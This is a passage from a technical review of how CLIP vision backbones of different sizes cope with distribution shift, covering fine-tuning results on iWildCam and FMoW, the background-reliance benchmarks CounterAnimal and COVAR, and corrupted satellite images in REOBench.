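| Backbone | Zero-shot, later years | Plain fine-tuning, ID | Plain fine-tuning, later years | FRR-FT, later years | Factor by which the shift divides the odds after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.7 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 54.7 | 1.36 |
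| ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 63.9 | 56.5 | 58.2 | 1.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.5 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 62.2 | 1.44 |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.1 | 73.3 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 1.39 |

(The study has two ID columns. The table uses the one whose zero-shot values match other groups' scores on the ID test set.)

On FMoW, each step up in size adds 4 to 5 points on the later images with either method. These numbers are easier to trust than those for iWildCam. Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues independently fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on FMoW in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (2023) and reached 55.6 percent on the later images, within a point of the 56.5 in the table. On iWildCam, the two groups' results for this backbone differ by 5 points (25.4 and 20.4).

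The last column, which compares the odds of a correct answer before and after the shift, barely changes with backbone size. The larger backbones are more accurate on later satellite images because they are more accurate on satellite images in general. If ViT-L/14 had lost as much on the odds scale as ViT-B/16 did, it would have scored 65.6 percent on the later images instead of 66.3.

### FLYP, AutoFT and SAE-FT

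Other fine-tuning methods raise the scores of ViT-B/16, but the results available for larger backbones are higher still.

FLYP (Finetune Like You Pretrain), a method by Goyal and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP with its original training objective. It pairs each labelled photo with a short text containing the class name and updates both encoders. Plain fine-tuning instead adds a linear classifier to the image encoder.

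AutoFT, the method of Choi and colleagues, searches for a loss function suited to the task. The loss is a weighted sum of nine terms, including the classification loss, FLYP's image-text loss and penalties on the distance from the pretrained weights. For each benchmark, the search fine-tunes the model for ten steps with each of 500 combinations of loss weights and training settings, then evaluates each result on 1,000 labelled images from a shifted distribution. For iWildCam, these images come from cameras absent from both the training and test sets. The full training run uses the best combination.

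SAE-FT takes a different approach. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, first train a sparse autoencoder on the pretrained model's image vectors. This is a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". For ViT-B/16 the dictionary has 2,048 features, of which 16 are active for any image. During fine-tuning, the method adds

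$$\lambda_{\mathrm{resid}}\big\|\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\big\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{add}}}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}\big|s_k^{\mathrm{ft}}\big|$$

to the classification loss. Here Δr is the change in the image vector since pretraining, Δs is the change in the feature activations, and $W_d$ turns activations back into a vector. The left term penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express. The sum runs over the features that were inactive for the image before fine-tuning ($s_k^0=0$) and penalises their new activations $s_k^{\mathrm{ft}}$, with p the size of the dictionary. The model can still strengthen or weaken the features it already used.

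The table lists macro F1 for iWildCam and worst-region accuracy on later images for FMoW. "Averaged" means the final weights are a mixture of the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights.

| Method | Backbone | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, frozen backbone | ViT-B/16 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
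| FLYP | ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| FLYP, averaged | ViT-B/16 | 52.5 | 37.1 | not given |
| SAE-FT | ViT-B/16 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |
| AutoFT | ViT-B/16 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| AutoFT, averaged | ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 39.3 | not given |
| FLYP | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 59.9 | 46.0 | not given |
| AutoFT, averaged | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 63.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |

The best scores for ViT-B/16 on new cameras are 38.1 with SAE-FT, 39.3 with AutoFT and 39.3 with FRR-FT. Three groups reached these similar scores with quite different methods, which suggests that about 39 is near the limit of what fine-tuning on the standard training set has so far achieved with that backbone. The differences among the methods are hard to interpret because SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs.

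On camera-trap images, ViT-L/14 scores 9 to 10 points higher than ViT-B/16 with FLYP and almost 13 points higher with AutoFT. The gap is wider with AutoFT because it improves on FLYP by 6 points with ViT-L/14 but only 2 to 3 points with ViT-B/16. On FMoW's worst region, ViT-L/14 is 9.5 points ahead with AutoFT, though part of that gap may come from weight averaging, which was used only for the larger model.

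These gaps are larger than the 5.9 points that Kamakshidasan and colleagues found with the standard ViT-L/14. The 336-pixel input may be one reason, since it gives the larger model almost three times as many tokens as ViT-B/16. But when Yuan and colleagues ran FLYP on ViT-L/14, apparently at the standard resolution, the model also scored 46.0 on new cameras. The higher resolution may therefore matter less than the training recipe.

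Differences in protocol can affect scores as much as the backbone does. AutoFT chooses its loss using labelled photos from extra cameras. When Choi and colleagues used photos from the training cameras instead, ViT-B/16's score on new cameras fell from 38.3 to 35.8, about the same as FLYP's score. Reported ViT-B/16 scores on the same benchmark also differ by 8 points for CaRot, a method that trains the model to agree with a running average of itself. Yuan and colleagues report 37.2, while Morelli and colleagues list 29.2 from an earlier study.

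Morelli and colleagues tested SAE-FT with ViT-L/14 only on ImageNet. ViT-L/14 averaged 76.0 percent on four variants, compared with 64.6 percent for ViT-B/16, so an 11-point gap remains there too.

### Does a larger backbone gain effective robustness?

A larger backbone could score higher on new cameras because it copes better with the shift or because it recognises animals better everywhere. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They plotted many networks' macro F1 on iWildCam's training cameras against that on its new cameras. The networks fall on two lines, as Miller and colleagues had found in earlier work. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lie on a higher line than those trained on iWildCam alone, so they do better on new cameras at the same training-camera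 score.

Ramanujan and colleagues then fine-tuned five CLIP models. Two were ResNet-50s trained on 15 million image-text pairs each, and three were OpenAI's vision transformers, trained on 400 million. All five fell on the same line as the ImageNet-pretrained networks, with the stronger CLIP models further along it.

After fine-tuning on camera traps, neither the much larger pretraining set nor the larger backbone gave CLIP any visible effective robustness over an ordinary pretrained network. In contrast, the effective robustness of zero-shot CLIP on the ImageNet variants rises with model size. Ramanujan and colleagues call the fine-tuning result preliminary, and five models are too few to rule out a small effect of size. Their main experiments concern pretraining data rather than backbones.

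The scores in the tables above allow a rough check on more models. Macro F1 is not a probability, but the same rescaling as for odds, F/(1 − F), makes drops from different starting points comparable. The factor by which the shift reduces this quantity is

$$\frac{F_{\mathrm{ID}}/(1-F_{\mathrm{ID}})}{F_{\mathrm{OOD}}/(1-F_{\mathrm{OOD}})}.$$

For AutoFT with averaged weights, it is 1.63 with ViT-B/16 and 1.61 with the 336-pixel ViT-L/14. If the larger backbone had lost exactly as much on this scale as the smaller one, it would have scored 51.7 on new cameras, and it scored 52.0. Its higher score on the training cameras thus accounts for nearly all of the 13-point gap. With FRR-FT the factor is 2.07 for ResNet-50, 1.49 for ViT-B/32, 1.65 for ViT-B/16 and 1.60 for ViT-L/14, so the transformers show no benefit from size. (The check assumes a line with a slope of 1 on the logit scale. The fitted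 line may have a somewhat different slope.)

Two results for ViT-L/14 do not fit the pattern. After plain fine-tuning by Yuan and colleagues, its factor is only 1.41, compared with 1.64 to 1.70 for the smaller backbones, although the odd accuracies mentioned above make that run hard to rely on. The linear classifier on frozen ViT-L/14 has a factor of 1.42, compared with 1.78 for the one on frozen ViT-B/16. These two classifiers score within 3 points of each other on the training cameras but almost 8 points apart on new ones. They come from different research groups, but their results leave open the possibility that ViT-L/14 starts with more robust vectors and that fine-tuning removes much of the advantage.

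The fine-tuning method can also move a model off the line. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fitted their own line to ImageNet-pretrained networks on iWildCam, using average per-class accuracy. With the full training set, CLIP's ViT-B/16 was 3.6 points below the line when the classifier was fine-tuned first and then the whole model. It was 4.0 points above the line with WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights. Because the method made a difference of almost 8 points for one backbone, comparing backbone sizes is informative only when the method is the same. The benefit of WiSE-FT on iWildCam is uncertain, because Morelli and colleagues measured a lower macro F1 on new cameras with WiSE-FT (33.1) than with plain fine-tuning (35.6).

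Ramanujan and colleagues note that pretraining does not produce a separate line on FMoW, which fits the nearly constant factors for the four CLIP backbones there. On both benchmarks, a larger backbone is worth using for its accuracy under shift, but most of its advantage is already visible on the ID test set. Someone choosing between two backbones for new camera traps can therefore learn a good deal from their scores on existing traps.

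### When labels are scarce

Ecologists often have far fewer labelled photos than iWildCam provides. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 and a vision-only ViT-B/32 on random fractions of each training set. The table shows their scores on new cameras (macro F1) and on later satellite images (average accuracy):

| Share of training images | iWildCam, CLIP | iWildCam, vision-only | FMoW, CLIP | FMoW, vision-only |
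|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18.2 | 9.7 | 37.9 | 24.3 |
| 10% | 22.1 | 13.5 | 45.2 | 37.6 |
| 30% | 24.6 | 18.9 | 49.9 | 43.4 |
| 100% | 25.4 | 19.9 | 55.6 | 49.2 |

CLIP's advantage is largest with the fewest labels. The CLIP column for iWildCam also shows that more photos do little for a small backbone beyond a certain point, since going from 30 to 100 percent of the training set adds less than a point. A random fraction contains photos from mostly the same cameras as the full set, so the extra photos add few new backgrounds. On FMoW the same increase adds almost 6 points, slightly more than the step from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 in the results of Yuan and colleagues. (Vogt-Lowell and colleagues chose learning rates by OOD performance, so all these scores may be a little too high.)

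Averaging the weights from the last ten epochs raised the full-data scores of CLIP's ViT-B/32 to 27.8 on iWildCam and 58.0 percent on FMoW. Its camera-trap score was still well below that of Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/16.

Singh and colleagues found a case in which a smaller transformer did best. They kept each backbone frozen and trained a classifier on between 1,370 and 25,931 iWildCam photos. ViT-S/16, with 22 million parameters, had a per-class accuracy of 20.0 percent on new cameras, averaged over three training-set sizes, compared with 19.7 percent for ViT-B/16, which has four times as many parameters. A ViT-S/16 also beat its larger counterpart on tissue images from Camelyon17, but the larger model was better on ImageNet.

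This is weak evidence against larger CLIP backbones. The difference on iWildCam is 0.3 points, and neither model was CLIP. Both had learned from ImageNet photos without labels or captions, through MSN, a method that matches partly masked images with complete ones. When Singh and colleagues compared two CLIP backbones in the same way, ViT-B/16 scored 19.1 percent on new cameras and the smaller ResNet-50 scored 14.2 percent. ViT-B/16 also led by nearly 6 points on the training cameras, so this advantage wasn't specific to the shift either.

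## Animals on unusual backgrounds: backbone size against pretraining data

Images from a new camera trap differ in much more than background, so results on iWildCam cannot show whether small backbones do worse because they rely more on the background. CounterAnimal, a set of animal photos sorted by background, tests this more directly. Larger CLIP models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on it when an animal appears against an unusual background, but most of that improvement comes from recognising animals better on all backgrounds.

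### Sorting photos by background

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal because the ImageNet variants mainly test for weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. They chose animals that are ImageNet classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos of each from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed mislabelled and unclear photos, including those in which the animal was mostly hidden or did not take up most of the picture. Then they labelled the background of each remaining photo with one of 14 words, such as "snow", "grass" or "sky".

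Next, they had a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M classify the photos zero-shot, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photos on the background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group, and those on the background with the lowest became its "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos. The model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 percent on grass, and 87.8 percent of vultures against the sky but 41.8 percent in trees.

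Because Wang and colleagues removed photos of small or hidden animals, CounterAnimal says little about the cases where coarse patches should hurt most.

### The grid of backbones and datasets

Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models on the same photos. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hard photos, averaged over the animals, with the drop from the easy photos in brackets. DataComp-1B and DFN are strictly filtered web datasets.

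| Backbone | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI | DataComp-1B | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 37.0 (30.2) | 48.7 (24.2) | 45.6 (23.5) | 53.7 (22.2) | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2 (20.9) | 53.2 (20.0) | 56.6 (16.5) | 64.2 (16.1) | 70.6 (14.4) |
| ViT-L/14 | 63.3 (17.6) | 66.3 (16.0) | 70.3 (15.1) | 79.9 (9.4) | 80.6 (10.2) |
| ViT-H/14 | not tested | 73.1 (12.6) | not tested | not tested | 79.1 (9.4) |
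| ViT-bigG/14 | not tested | 77.0 (10.6) | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The DFN models use 2 billion pairs, except ViT-H/14, which uses 5 billion.)

Among models trained on LAION-2B, the accuracy drop on unusual backgrounds shrinks from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. These models were all trained for 32 to 34 billion samples, so neither the dataset nor the length of training explains the trend. The drop also shrinks with size in OpenAI's ResNets, from 23.3 points for ResNet-50 to 13.5 for RN50x64.

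More data of the same kind helps much less. ViT-B/16's accuracy drops 20.9 points when it is trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 when it is trained on LAION-2B, even though LAION-2B has five times as many pairs and the model trained on it saw nearly three times as many samples. The DataComp model drops only 16.1 points after about 13 billion samples, and the DFN model 14.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger backbones and better data reduce reliance on the background, but that more data alone does not.

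Better data can make up for a large difference in size. ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scores 70.6 percent on the hard photos, and OpenAI's much larger ViT-L/14 scores 70.3. They are also about equal on the easy photos, at 85.0 and 85.4 percent. But the larger backbone gains from better data too. ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B scores 80.6 percent on the hard photos, 10 points more than ViT-B/16 trained on the same dataset. With OpenAI's data, the gap between the two sizes is 14 points.

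### Higher accuracy or less reliance on the background

A smaller drop in points does not necessarily mean that a model relies less on the background, because drops shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. On the logit scale, the drop for ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B is

$$\mathrm{logit}(0.7318)-\mathrm{logit}(0.5318)=1.004-0.127\approx 0.88.$$

For ViT-bigG/14 the loss on this scale is 1.952 − 1.206 ≈ 0.75. If the larger model had lost as much as the smaller one, it would have scored 74.6 percent on the hard photos, a drop of 13.0 points. The larger model's actual drop is 9.4 points smaller than the smaller model's. Higher accuracy on animals in general accounts for 7.0 of those points, and a weaker effect of the background accounts for the other 2.4.

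The next table does the same for all the LAION-2B models. The "expected" column comes from a line fitted on the logit scale to the 15 ImageNet-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{hard}})\approx 1.15\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{easy}})-0.95.$$

| Backbone, LAION-2B | Easy | Hard | Factor by which the hard backgrounds divide the odds | Expected on hard | Difference |
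|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.9 | 48.7 | 2.8 | 54.8 | −6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 2.4 | 55.1 | −1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 2.4 | 69.2 | −2.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 2.2 | 75.2 | −2.1 |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 2.4 | 77.1 | −3.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 2.1 | 78.4 | −1.5 |

From ViT-B/16 upwards, the models lie 1.5 to 3.8 points below the line, and the gap shows no consistent relation to size. Wang and colleagues report that larger backbones also gain effective robustness, but no such gain is visible with this baseline. Among OpenAI's models, hard backgrounds hurt the larger backbone more, dividing the odds by 2.5 for ViT-L/14 and by 2.1 for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32 is the only backbone that falls clearly below the line whatever its training data, by 4 to 10 points.

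The advantage of filtered data looks much the same. For ViT-B/16, the factor is 2.4 with LAION-2B, 2.4 with DFN-2B and 2.3 with DataComp-1B. Filtering makes the model much better at recognising animals on both easy and hard backgrounds.

The choice of prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues mostly used the single prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name, but they also tried averaging OpenAI's 80 prompts. With the average, accuracy drops by 15.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.8 for ViT-H/14, both trained on LAION-2B, and the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 2.0 to 2.1 for both models.

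### Photos chosen by one model's failures

CounterAnimal used one CLIP model's mistakes to decide which photos count as hard. This could make CLIP look worse than models trained on ImageNet labels, and ViT-B/32 look worse than other CLIP backbones.

The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 drops only 10.0 points on CounterAnimal, less than any CLIP ViT-B/16, but a CLIP model was used to choose the photos. The same objection applies in reverse to ImageNet-A, whose photos were chosen using an ImageNet-trained network. Wang and colleagues say they needed a CLIP model because they wanted to find the spurious features that CLIP learns. To check their procedure, they repeated it using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the easy and hard backgrounds, which produced CounterAnimal-I. On the original set, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 drops 15.4 points and CLIP's ResNet-50 drops 23.3. On CounterAnimal-I,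 the ImageNet-trained model drops 27.7 points and CLIP's drops 18.3. Whether the ImageNet-trained or the CLIP ResNet-50 looks more robust therefore depends on which kind of model was used to choose the photos.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hard backgrounds are rare in CLIP's training data. They searched LAION-5B, the collection that LAION-2B comes from, for the 100 images closest to each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Among images of African hunting dogs, for example, 78 showed grass and 3 trees. This supports the idea that CLIP learns which backgrounds usually accompany an animal, though some counts are too small to be informative. For the jaguar, they found no images with the easy background and three with the hard one.

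The objection is stronger for ViT-B/32. The model used to select the photos drops 30.2 points, compared with 22.2 to 24.2 for the same architecture trained on other datasets. Wang and colleagues therefore leave ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their conclusions about size and data. They suggest that the selection overfitted mainly to the prompt, because averaging 80 prompts cuts that model's drop to 23.5 points. But with those prompts it still drops at least 3 points more than the other ViT-B/32 models.

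Comparing results on CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I gives an estimate of how much ViT-B/32 models are hurt by having a ViT-B/32 choose CounterAnimal's photos. Across the models trained on OpenAI's data, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, the average drop on CounterAnimal is 5.8 points larger for ViT-B/32 than for ViT-B/16. On CounterAnimal-I, the difference is 3.1 points, while the average drop for ViT-B/16 is nearly the same (16.6 points, against 17.5 on CounterAnimal). The selection may therefore account for nearly half of ViT-B/32's extra drop on CounterAnimal.

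Still larger backbones also help less on CounterAnimal-I. Among the LAION-2B models, the drop goes from 16.5 points for ViT-B/16 to 12.4 for ViT-bigG/14, an improvement of 4 points instead of 9. Measured in odds, the larger model loses slightly more than the smaller one. The backgrounds that mislead an ImageNet-trained network are not the ones that mislead CLIP most, so this is an imperfect replacement for the original test, but the results give no evidence that size reduces reliance on the background.

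### How many errors does the background cause?

CounterAnimal compares photos of different individual animals, and these photos differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while a flamingo in water is standing. *Concept Regions Matter* therefore criticises the benchmark for treating every loss of accuracy as an effect of the background.

The study introduces a method for finding which part of an image a prediction depends on. It groups the image's patches into seven clusters with similar content, such as fur or water, and hides one cluster at a time from the token that summarises the image. If s is the original similarity between the image and the predicted class name, and $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster k hidden, the importance of the cluster is

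$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}.$$

The researchers turn these weights into a heat map and use a separate segmentation model to outline the object. They count an error as background-driven if the map overlaps more with the background than with the object.

By this measure, backgrounds cause few of ViT-B/16's errors on CounterAnimal. The model misclassifies 32.1 percent of the easy photos and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. The background causes 6.2 percent of the errors on easy photos and 7.3 percent of those on hard photos, which amounts to 2.0 percent of all easy photos and 3.4 percent of all hard ones. Background-driven errors therefore account for only about a tenth of the extra mistakes on hard photos. About 60 percent of the errors on CounterAnimal are confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, in which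 ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B ranks the right animal first for only 53.2 percent of the hard photos but in its top five guesses for 84.6 percent.

However, the heat map could understate the role of the background. If a model gives two similar kinds of bird nearly equal scores, the water behind the bird could make it predict the wrong one. Most of the similarity to the predicted class would still come from the bird, so the method would classify the error as driven by the object.

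Removing the background is a more direct test. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to cut out each object, placed it on a grey background, enlarged it to fill the image and classified it. This raised accuracy on five benchmarks with misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal. Backgrounds or neighbouring objects therefore seem to cause some errors, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because enlarging the object also gives the model more detail, and one version of the method uses the correct label to choose which cut-out to classify, which raises accuracy by itself.

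### COVAR

*Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a benchmark that keeps the object in a photo and changes its surroundings. The researchers took 50 ImageNet photos of each of 33 classes, 19 of them animals, and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room or a railway track. From these 33,000 images they made another 363,000 by turning, flipping, cropping, shifting or shrinking the object, or by showing it from another angle. In a survey described in the supplement, 41 people gave the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object.

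Some backgrounds strongly bias CLIP toward a particular label. It often labels railway tracks "locomotive" or "freight car", and it labelled an elephant on a railway track a freight car once the researchers shrank the elephant in the image.

The table shows results for ten of the 18 models tested. The share of all images, which is the share of errors multiplied by the error rate, allows a fairer comparison between models of different accuracy.

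| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Share of all images | Background-driven share of errors, shrunken object | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 38.2 | 29.8 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 33.9 | 25.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 30.1 | 21.6 |
| DataComp ViT-B/32 at 256 pixels | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 50.7 | 38.4 |
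| DataComp ViT-B/16 | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 30.5 | 22.2 |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 30.2 | 20.4 |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 35.5 | 24.8 |
| LAION-2B ViT-H/14 | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 32.7 | 21.7 |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14 | 63.2 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 29.4 | 18.2 |

When only the background changes, larger models are more accurate but make almost as many errors caused by the background. These errors affect 7.3 to 7.5 percent of images for the three OpenAI transformers, and 6.8 percent for both ViT-L/14 and ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B. The gain in accuracy must therefore come from fewer errors of other kinds, such as confusing similar classes.

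Backbone size and pretraining data also affect accuracy itself less on COVAR than on CounterAnimal. Going from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14 with LAION-2B adds 10.7 points on CounterAnimal's hard photos but only 1.9 on COVAR's new backgrounds. The DFN-2B version of ViT-L/14 is 14 points more accurate than the LAION-2B version on the hard photos but slightly less accurate on COVAR, at 59.1 percent. One possible reason is that COVAR's settings, which include sharks in living rooms, are much stranger than CounterAnimal's, where people actually photographed the animals.

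A larger backbone seems to help more when the object is small. On COVAR's images with shrunken objects, background-driven errors fall from 29.8 percent of images for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 21.6 percent for its ViT-L/14. These images are the part of COVAR most like camera-trap photos of distant animals, and the drop fits the idea that coarse patches mix small animals with their surroundings. About a third of ViT-bigG/14's errors on these images are still background-driven.

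The measurement may exaggerate the problem for ViT-B/32. Its heat map consists of large squares, so when an object is smaller than one square, the map must cover some background even if the model responds only to the object. On normal-sized objects, ViT-B/32 makes more background-driven errors than ViT-B/16 when trained on DataComp data, but slightly fewer when trained on OpenAI's data.

### Background in the image vectors

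Wang and colleagues proved that contrastive training can make a model rely on backgrounds. Their proof covers a simplified version of CLIP with two classes and linear encoders, in which each image has one feature for the object and one for the background. Let p be the share of training pairs whose background matches the class, μ the strength of the background feature, and σ² the variance of the object feature, whose strength is 1. When the background does not match, the share of errors is at least about

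$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{D}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is a positive number. The theorem covers strong background features, with μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2, and values of p close to 1. The fraction is then zero or negative, or at most barely above zero, so the model misclassifies at least about half of these images, which is no better than guessing. The proof already assumes a model with ample parameters for its training data, so adding more would not help. Real backbones are not linear, and the theorem cannot predict how two of them compare, but it gives no reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

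Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, looked for the background in the image vectors. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 images and compared each image's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the background alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.81 for ViT-L/14, and Zaazou and Thomas take such high values to mean that the background remains strongly encoded. The two sizes hardly differ, but the measure is a weak one. If an encoder ignored the background completely, and the vectors for the object and the background had a cosine similarity of c, the score would be

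$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

which already reaches 0.81 when c is 0.31.

Zaazou and Thomas's main experiment is more informative, because it suggests that a small backbone can learn to ignore backgrounds. It uses Waterbirds, a test in which land birds and water birds appear on both land and water backgrounds. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data classifies 74.5 percent of the images correctly zero-shot, but only 51.3 percent in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They retrained the encoder to give the same object nearly the same vector on many different backgrounds, then trained a linear classifier on its output. Accuracy in the worst combination rose above 90 percent, even though the classifier's training photos showed every water bird on water and every land bird on land. This is a favourable case, because the retraining used birds and backgrounds from the same collections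 as the test images. Still, the result suggests that ViT-B/16's reliance on backgrounds comes more from its training than from a lack of capacity.

The best evidence that larger models resist spurious cues comes from Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*. They trained sparse autoencoders, as in SAE-FT, on the final image vectors of several CLIP models, with 30,000 components each. For each component j they estimated how much it contributes to the similarity y between an image and a class name:

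$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the component's activation. If a component contributes far more to a confident wrong answer than it normally does for that class (by three standard deviations), the method flags it, and the researchers then inspect the images by hand. This turned up 57 cases of spurious correlations, along with more than 170 failures with other causes, such as the two meanings of "crane".

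Dreyer and colleagues then tested how well each model separates true images of a class from these misleading ones. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a random true image gets a higher similarity than a random misleading one. Larger models consistently scored better. They also better separated the class from ordinary images of other classes, so at least part of the improvement again comes from general accuracy.

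The comparison between sizes also has two weaknesses. First, Dreyer and colleagues searched for failures with ViT-B/16, which puts that model at a disadvantage against ViT-L/14, just as CounterAnimal's selection does for ViT-B/32. Second, each step up in size also changes something else. The patch size changes between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and the training data changes from DataComp to DFN-5B between ViT-L/14 and the largest model, ViT-H/14.

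Dreyer and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on a frozen backbone's image vectors were more vulnerable to spurious correlations than zero-shot classification with text. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, such a classifier had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Adding red to the images reduced its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 percent.

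## Corrupted satellite images: two sizes of remote-sensing CLIP

A larger backbone does not always improve the robustness of CLIP models that were further trained on satellite and aerial images. On REOBench, a benchmark of artificially degraded images, ViT-L/14 loses less performance than ViT-B/32 in scene classification, but more in semantic segmentation and object detection. Most of this extra loss comes from two kinds of pixel noise, and ViT-L/14's smaller patches may explain it better than its larger number of parameters.

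### RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP

RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP both start from a general CLIP model and continue its contrastive training on images taken from above. In *RemoteCLIP*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the existing captioned datasets together had only about 13,000 images, and that ViT-L/14 overfitted badly on so few. They used simple rules to turn the object labels of 14 other datasets into captions, bringing the total to 165,745 images with five captions each.

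They trained a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-L/14 on this set for the same number of steps, but list a batch size of 256 for the two smaller models and 28 for ViT-L/14. The largest model thus processed about 3 million samples and the others about 28 million each.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *RS5M and GeoRSCLIP*) collected 5 million image-text pairs to train GeoRSCLIP. About 3 million came from public web datasets, which they filtered for aerial and satellite views. The rest were satellite images without captions, so they used a captioning model to generate the text. This second group includes 727,144 training images from FMoW, so FMoW is not a clean test of how GeoRSCLIP handles unfamiliar images.

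### Twelve corruptions at five strengths

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, tested models for satellite and aerial images on six tasks. Three of these (captioning, answering questions and locating a described object) involved only models built on large language models. The other three compare RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP in two sizes, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14:

- **Scene classification** uses 2,000 test images from AID, a dataset with 30 kinds of scene. The score is accuracy.
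- **Semantic segmentation** assigns a class to every pixel, here in 2,016 image tiles of the German city of Potsdam. The score is mean IoU. For each class, this divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the total area that either covers.
- **Object detection** means drawing boxes around objects of 20 classes, in 11,738 images from a dataset called DIOR. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the objects without false alarms.

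The researchers trained on clean images and then degraded the test images in 12 ways. Three imitate weather and light (haze, clouds, and changed brightness and contrast). Six imitate faults in the sensor or the transmission (two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, missing stripes and JPEG compression). The last three rotate, shrink or shift the image. Each corruption has five strengths. Haze blends 20 to 60 percent white into the image, and salt-and-pepper noise turns 0.5 to 5 percent of the pixels black or white.

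With $S_{\mathrm{clean}}$ for the score on clean images and $S_k$ for the score under corruption k, the performance drop is

$$\Delta = S_{\mathrm{clean}}-\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}S_k .$$

| Task | Model | Clean, ViT-B | Clean, ViT-L | Corrupted, ViT-B | Corrupted, ViT-L | Drop, ViT-B | Drop, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | RemoteCLIP | 96.9 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
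| Classification | GeoRSCLIP | 96.9 | 97.4 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Segmentation | RemoteCLIP | 50.3 | 56.7 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Segmentation | GeoRSCLIP | 51.4 | 56.8 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
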